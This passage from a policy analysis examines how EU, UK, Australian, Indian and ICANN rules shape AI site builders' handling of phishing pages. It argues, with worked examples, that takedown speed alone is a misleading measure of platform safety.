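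The reasoning behind *Russmedia* also fits phishing better than its rule does. Removing the advertisement could not retrieve the copies, just as removing a phishing page cannot retrieve passwords already entered. A legislator could use the same argument to require phishing checks before publication.

### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation deals mainly with banks and other payment companies, but it also lets them recover some refunds from hosts that leave reported fraud online. Under the basic rule described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it will be liable to a bank that has reimbursed a customer. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), negotiators considered broader liability for technology companies but kept only this right to recover money from hosts.

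Article 78(1a) of the final compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April requires a host to compensate a bank for what the bank refunded after a fraudulent payment. The rule applies when illegal content stored by the host led to the payment and the host failed to meet the Digital Services Act's conditions on knowledge and removal. The recitals expressly rule out a general duty to search for pages that impersonate a bank.

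The regulation will also make it harder for hosts to claim that nobody told them about a fraudulent page. Banks will have to report fraudulent content to the host without undue delay, through the Digital Services Act's notice system. They will also share information about those notices with each other, so several banks may have a record of when one of them reported a page.

None of this is in force yet. According to the Council's voting results, the member states adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so banks probably won't be able to use them before autumn 2028.

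### A refund two days after the report

Suppose Northmere is an EU bank and reports the fake page to the builder at 9:00 on Monday, giving the page's address and a screenshot. The builder does nothing. At 9:00 on Wednesday a customer enters a password, and the attacker transfers €2,000 without the customer's consent. The customer tells Northmere that afternoon.

Northmere would have to refund the money quickly even under current law. CJEU's *Payment services* (2026) summarises an October ruling about a woman in Poland who lost about €700 through a copy of her bank's website. The Court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can later try to recover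 the money from the customer, but it must prove gross negligence.

The customer in the example should therefore have the €2,000 back by Thursday evening. To recover that money from the builder today, Northmere would need a claim under national law.

Under the new regulation, Northmere could take up to 15 business days to investigate if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence. Once it had paid, it could claim €2,000 from the builder. It would have to prove that the page was illegal and led to the payment, and that the builder knew about the page and did not act expeditiously. The builder would struggle to justify taking two days, since it only had to disable a page on its own servers.

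The incentive looks weaker across a whole campaign. Suppose 100 customers each lose €2,000, arriving at the rate that Oest and colleagues found, and Northmere reports the page as soon as anyone detects it. By then 63 have already visited. Another three visit in the hour after the report, and the last 34 come later. If a court considered an hour quick enough, the bill would be:

| Builder's response | Customers who lose money | Total stolen | Builder pays | Bank pays |
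|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the page after one hour | 66 | €132,000 | €0 | €132,000 |
| Ignores the report | 100 | €200,000 | €68,000 | €132,000 |

The builder saves €68,000 by responding to the report. Finding the page before the bank does could protect up to 66 more people, but it would not save the builder any more money. Refusing to write the page would not save it more money either, as long as its takedowns were fast.

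The calculation assumes that the builder pays only for losses its delay caused. Article 78(1a) does not expressly include that limit. It refers to payments arising from the illegal content, so Northmere could argue that a builder that ignored the report owes the full €200,000, including the losses of people who visited earlier. The builder would reply that it had met every condition when those people visited. The builder has the better argument, because the recitals leave claims between banks and hosts to national law, which often requires a causal link.

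The regulation takes its definition of a host from the Digital Services Act, which defines hosting as storing information that a user provided. If the builder's model wrote the page, a court might decide that the page did not come from the user. The builder would then lose its exemption, but it might not be a "host" of that page for Article 78(1a) either, which would leave the bank to rely on national law. A builder might therefore argue in one case that the user wrote the page and in another that its own model did.

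### The UK's duty to prevent fraud

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to act before anyone reports a problem. Its list of priority offences includes fraud by false representation and making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Services must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal content of these kinds and to reduce the risk that criminals use the service to commit or facilitate the offences. They also need systems that minimise how long such content stays online, and must remove it swiftly once they know of it.

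These duties concern a company's systems, so a single missed phishing page is not necessarily a breach. But a company with no preventive measures could be in breach even if its takedown team answered every report within minutes. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company in breach up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Of the laws discussed here, the duty to reduce the risk of facilitating fraud most clearly supports refusal. If an attacker exports a fake Northmere page and hosts it elsewhere, the builder has nothing to take down, but its service has still helped with the fraud. Refusing to write the page, or at least checking prompts for obvious signs of phishing, would be a natural way to reduce that risk.

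The Act's duties apply to user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared, so whether they cover an AI site builder depends on how people use it. A builder with a gallery where users can open and remix each other's projects seems to fit the definition. The Act treats content that a user creates with an automated tool as the user's own, so the European question of who provided the page matters less.

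It is harder to apply the Act to an ordinary published site, because a bank customer who follows an emailed link to the fake Northmere page would have to count as a user of the builder. The Act supports that reading in that a person can be a user without registering. But the same reading could cover nearly every web host, which would greatly extend a law aimed mainly at social media and search engines.

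The Act's separate duties on fraudulent advertising cover paid advertisements on the largest social media and search services. They could apply to an advertisement that leads people to a phishing site, but not to a builder just because it hosts the site.

### Australia's framework

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, goes furthest in requiring companies to act before anyone reports a scam. Companies in regulated sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, share intelligence about them with the regulator, and give customers a way to complain. The maximum penalty exceeds A$50 million, and victims can sue for losses caused by a breach of these duties.

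The framework also has its own safe harbour for action against suspected scams. A company that blocks something in good faith while it investigates is protected from liability for up to 28 days, provided that its response is proportionate and it promptly reverses the block if the suspicion proves wrong. This suits AI site builders, which often have enough evidence to suspend a page but not to be certain that it is a scam. But an honest shop owner could lose several weeks of trade if the builder investigated slowly.

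However, the duties apply only to sectors that the government designates. It has named banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms as the first. The only platforms included are those for social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. An AI site builder is none of these. A company that also ran a messaging service could have duties for that service but not for the websites it hosts.

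Extending the framework to builders would change their incentives considerably. "Reasonable steps" to prevent scams could include refusing a request for a fake bank page, scanning finished projects and verifying accounts. A builder that relied only on reports would have trouble showing that it had tried to detect scams.

### India's three-hour deadline

India, by contrast, sets a fixed deadline for removal. Since 20 February 2026, intermediaries have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or a notice from an authorised government officer. India's Information Technology Act expressly counts web-hosting companies as intermediaries, so an AI site builder with users in India should be covered as a host.

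The three-hour deadline runs from the official order, not from the first victim or the bank's report. Even if an officer sent the order at the moment of detection, about 72% of victims could visit the site before the deadline. In practice, the bank first has to persuade an official to send the order. If the bank complains directly to the builder, a longer limit seems to apply. The same amendment cut that limit from 72 hours to 36, but an average campaign would be over by then.

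India's 2026 amendment also requires companies that offer AI tools to take technical measures against certain unlawful synthetic media, which rewards refusal. But it defines synthetic media as realistic images, audio and video of people or events, which probably excludes a copied sign-in page. For phishing, the Indian rules mainly reward a builder that can act on an official order at any hour.

A builder that always meets the takedown deadline could still lose its safe harbour. The Information Technology Act generally protects hosts only if they follow the removal rules and do not select or modify the information they transmit. A company that stores a customer's finished files can easily meet the second condition, but one whose model wrote the files may not, however quickly it removes them.

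## Takedown speed as the measure of a platform

Under several of these laws, a host's compliance depends on how quickly it acts once it knows about a page. Customers and regulators could likewise rank AI site builders mainly by takedown time and let each company decide how much to refuse. Companies that sell takedowns already recommend this measure. Netcraft tells brand owners that time to resolution is "the only metric that reflects whether users were actually protected".

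### The case for speed, premise by premise

The case for judging a platform by takedown speed rests on four premises: a page's purpose is clearer once it is live, outsiders can measure speed, honest users meet fewer refusals, and attackers who are refused can use other tools.

A live page does provide evidence that a draft lacks. If thousands of Northmere customers receive an email about a suspended card, with a link to a sign-in page, the page's author is clearly not a contractor working for the bank. But some customers will have typed in their passwords before anyone forwards the email to the builder. Waiting for this evidence makes sense when a project is ambiguous, but not when the project's files already make its purpose clear, because customers will give away their passwords in the meantime.

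Outsiders can measure takedown speed without a company's help, as Lee and colleagues did by revisiting phishing addresses, but they can't see how many requests a builder refuses. They can send test prompts, as Guardio Labs did, but the results depend on which prompts they choose. Outsiders see only the end of a takedown, and even that can be unclear. In *Measuring & Attributing Disruption*, Bunton (2026) describes this difficulty for the NetBeacon Institute, a non-commercial body that tracks phishing and malware across the domain name system. If a server refuses access, the host may have suspended the account, or the site may be blocking visitors from the researcher's location.

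The choice of method can also change the result a lot. The DNS Research Federation measured how often registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which run endings such as .com, disabled domains reported for phishing or malware. In early 2025 they disabled about 20% within 24 hours and 55% within a week. NetBeacon's monthly rates were between 80% and 90%. According to the Federation, these were higher because NetBeacon allowed 30 days for action, counted a domain only once in that time, and probably included action by hosting companies.

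Neither figure would help anyone compare AI site builders. The Federation left out services that give customers a subdomain, as most AI site builders do. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that phishing domains stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection, but it also excluded website builders.

Under a speed standard, honest users would get fewer refusals but might have more pages taken down by mistake, because very fast removal has to rely on scans. The bank's contractor might get the AI to build the page, then lose it a minute after publishing it.

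Attackers can switch to other tools when a builder removes their pages, just as they can when it refuses to make them. Netcraft reports that attacks on its customers fell by 44% over five years while attacks elsewhere kept rising, and says that attackers move to easier targets. If so, fast takedown displaces attacks too, and the availability of other tools isn't by itself a reason to prefer it to refusal.

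### Two platforms, 1,000 attackers each

Even if all four premises were true, the platform with the better speed figure could have more victims. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use each of two platforms, and each attacker's site would reach 100 victims if it stayed up. On the victim curve used earlier, a site reaches 7 of them in one hour, 42 in six hours and all 100 in 21 hours.

Platform A refuses nobody. It removes 900 phishing sites after one hour but takes 21 hours to find the other 100. Platform B stops 700 attempts before publication and removes each of the other 300 sites after six hours.

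| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped before publication | 0 | 700 |
| Sites published | 1,000 | 300 |
| Victims | 900 × 7 + 100 × 100 = 16,300 | 300 × 42 = 12,600 |
| Median takedown time | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Mean takedown time | 3 hours | 6 hours |

Platform A's median and mean takedown times are much better than Platform B's, yet it has 29% more victims. The 100 sites it was slowest to find account for 10,000 of its victims. If it had found those sites within an hour too, its total would have fallen to 7,000, well below B's, but its median would not have changed.

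The comparison leaves out what the 700 attackers refused by B do next. Together they could have reached 70,000 people. If they reach more than 3,700 people elsewhere, just over 5% of those 70,000, B's refusals and slower takedowns lead to more victims in total than A's approach.

But A's attackers may also carry on after losing their pages. Counting both refusal and takedown, A spares 83,700 people and B spares 87,400. If the same share of those people later fall for a page elsewhere, B stays ahead unless that share is 100%. A can come out ahead only if refusal displaces more harm than takedown does. For example, if half of the people spared by refusal become victims elsewhere, A is ahead as long as the share for takedown is below about 47%.

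### Ways to flatter a takedown figure

The easiest way for a platform to improve its takedown time is to start measuring late. If a bank reports A's slowest 100 sites at hour 20, A can truthfully say that it removed every site within an hour of the report.

Lovable's 24-hour promise covers only "confirmed violations", so the 24 hours may not include the time Lovable takes to confirm one. PhishDestroy (2026), an anonymous tracker of phishing sites, recorded a fake Coinbase help page on Lovable that went offline 1,035 hours, or about 43 days, after detection. It is unclear when Lovable learned of the page, but the delay would be consistent with its promise if it confirmed the violation only on the last day.

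Takedown times are hard to compare when they are measured from different starting points. The *Digital Service Act* report from Gandi, a hosting company, gives a median of 2.1 hours from receipt of a notice, across all kinds of illegal content. Axur, which sells takedowns, reports a median "uptime" of 9.76 hours for phishing in 2025, about 18 times Netcraft's 33 minutes. Axur may be slower, or it may count time before detection that Netcraft leaves out.

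A platform can also lower its median takedown time by counting easy removals. Suppose a builder removes 100 phishing sites in a month, in a median of ten hours. If its software also deletes 150 abandoned copies within a minute of publication, the median for all 250 drops to less than a minute, although the original 100 sites still deceive as many people as before.

Deadlines can distort a company's priorities even when the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020), a white paper by Facebook's head of content policy, considers a rule that platforms must remove hate speech within 24 hours of a report. Such a rule might lead companies to stop searching for hate speech themselves and to review reports in the order they arrive. They would then spend time on rarely seen posts that are close to the deadline while other posts go viral. Facebook had an interest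 in avoiding strict deadlines, but the argument applies well to phishing, where a few campaigns catch most of the victims.

In a commentary on the white paper, Lawfare adds that speed targets can encourage platforms to remove too much. A builder could suspend every page as soon as anybody complained and leave the owner to appeal. If a competitor falsely reported a shop, the builder's statistics might count the shop's removal as a very fast takedown.

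The most serious omission is sites that the company never finds or never removes. They have no takedown time, so they don't affect the average. In the tests by Saha Roy and colleagues, 000webhost's median takedown time of 45 minutes covered only the 59% of pages it removed.

The domain registrar NiceNIC (2026) reported that it dealt with 96% of flagged domains in December 2025 in an average of 36 hours, which it said put it ahead of the industry standard. It also described 36 hours as the time within which it handled 96% of the domains, and elsewhere as a median. These three statistics are unlikely to have the same value.

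The 96% is also based on only 409 domains. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, found that 157,970 of the domains NiceNIC registered in 2025 were on blocklists and apparently malicious. That was 87.6% of its new registrations under generic endings such as .com, the highest share in their ranking of registrars.

A blocklist entry doesn't prove that a domain is malicious, and Farzaneh (2026) compares such entries to hearsay. But NiceNIC's own later reports also suggest that 409 domains were a small part of the problem. In April 2026, NiceNIC received complaints about 10,314 domains, took an average of 2.0 days to respond and paused 79.1% of the domains. By June, it took 2.6 days and paused 51.8%.

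### Better measures, and who could audit them

YouTube faced a similar problem with videos that break its rules. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that gets 100 views in the day or more before its removal with one that gets thousands in a few hours. The second video does more harm, although it comes down sooner. YouTube therefore estimates the share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos. Its reviewers judge a sample of videos, which can include some that its detection systems missed. In late 2020, the estimate was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000.

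An AI site builder could publish several measures that together cover harm to victims and to honest users:

| Measure | What takedown speed alone misses | Who could audit it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from publication to removal, including the slowest 5% | Time before detection, and sites that stay up for days | An auditor with access to the builder's logs |
| Victims per malicious site | The difference between an unvisited page and a large campaign | Banks, using their own fraud records |
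| Malicious sites published per 10,000 projects | Attempts stopped by refusal or a pre-publication check | An auditor reviewing a random sample of projects |
| Share of malicious sites made by repeat offenders | Attackers who return after a takedown | An auditor with account and payment records |
| Wrongful removals and refusals | Harm to honest users | A regulator or auditor reviewing a random sample of decisions |

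No single measure is enough. Platform A still looks better on victims per malicious site, with 16.3 compared with 42 for B. But if each platform has a million projects, A publishes 10 malicious sites per 10,000 projects and B publishes 3. Multiplying the two measures gives 163 victims per 10,000 projects for A and 126 for B, which correctly ranks B as better.

When a phishing page sends what visitors type to an outside server, the builder can only estimate the number of victims by counting visits, excluding those from scanners and researchers. A bank could check those estimates against its own records, but only for its own customers.

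Estimating the number of malicious sites per 10,000 projects requires a large sample. If an auditor checked 10,000 random projects on each platform, A's sample would contain about 10 malicious sites and B's about 3, but chance could easily bring the two counts together or even reverse them. With 100,000 projects each, the expected counts would be 100 and 30, and chance would be very unlikely to reverse them. But at one minute per project, that would take almost 1,700 hours for each platform. The auditor could save time by sampling more heavily from projects with many visitors and adjusting the result to account for the uneven sampling.

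Wrongful removals are hard to count. NiceNIC restored 350 of the 8,160 domains it paused in April 2026, or 4.29%. Some of those may have been hacked sites that their owners had since cleaned, in which case pausing them was not a mistake. Other owners may have lost a legitimate site and never complained. Wrongful refusals leave even less evidence, because most refused users probably reword the request or leave. To estimate their number, an auditor would have to read a sample of refused prompts, which means seeing users' private requests.

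Google hired Arnold Barnett to review how YouTube measures its violative view rate. He examined the company's documents, interviewed its data scientists and called the method "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021). An AI site builder could arrange a similar review, but people would trust it more if a regulator chose the reviewer.

### Existing practice at ICANN and NetBeacon

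Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that oversees generic domain names, has contractually required registrars to act "promptly" once they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains that the right speed depends on the circumstances, including the harm to victims and the risk of disrupting innocent users. In one example, a registrar learns of a fake bank page on a domain registered five days earlier and suspends the domain within two business days. ICANN treats this as prompt, although an average phishing campaign would be over by then.

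These duties do little directly against a phishing page on an AI site builder, because a registrar can suspend only a whole domain. Suspending lovable.app would take down every site on a Lovable subdomain. ICANN suggests that in such cases the registrar might notify the domain's owner or the web host, which leaves the builder to decide whether to remove the page.

ICANN considers more than speed when choosing which companies to investigate. According to its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it plans to review about five to seven registrars and registries each quarter, chosen by the concentration of reported abuse, how well they deal with it, suspicious clusters of registrations and past compliance. One test of success is whether reported domains stay up for less time over the next two quarters.

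Examining a company's whole system also seems to achieve more than handling complaints one at a time. CircleID's *The Reporting Gap* reports that ICANN's investigations led directly to action against more than 25,000 domains between April 2024 and April 2026. Changes that some registrars made after an investigation reportedly dealt with hundreds of thousands more.

ICANN may soon require registrars to check for related domains whenever they find a malicious one, under a proposal announced in January and described in Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2026). Rose and Aaron's study of .loan domains shows why this could help. Only 7.2% of the 76,892 blocklisted domains had left the system before they were a year old. The researchers linked about 31,800 more domains to them through shared registrars, hosting and naming patterns, and none of those had been suspended.

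NetBeacon also uses several measures. When ICANN approved the new duties, the NetBeacon Institute (2024) proposed judging them by the amount of abuse, its concentration at particular companies, the share of malicious domains dealt with and the time taken. Its main system checks each domain at increasing intervals, up to 12 hours apart, for 30 days. These checks can reveal a registrar that ignores reports for weeks, but the longer gaps are too wide to time a takedown to the nearest hour. In June 2026 Bunton said NetBeacon planned to publish median times and withhold fewer names.

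### Transparency reports in 2025 and 2026

The EU's new reporting template might eventually make hosts easier to compare. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says the template includes the time taken to act on notices, among other figures. The European Commission also lists the error rates of automated moderation among the required data. But the time taken to act on a notice, like Gandi's 2.1 hours, is counted only from the notice, when the phishing site is already online.

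A common format doesn't make the numbers reliable either. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight social media platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the individual decisions the same companies had sent to an EU database. Snapchat's report listed 2,961 actions prompted by ordinary users' notices, while the database contained 1,755,538. LinkedIn's figures were 484 and 24,570.

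The error rates can also mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate, but its recall, the share of violations it caught, was only 0.15%. The recall figure may be a mistake, but the two numbers are compatible if violations are rare. If 1% of projects on an AI site builder were phishing, a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

AI companies' reports also contain figures that are weak measures of harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned from July to December 2025 for violations of the company's terms in general. Such a count could rise because the company catches more offenders or because more offenders sign up.
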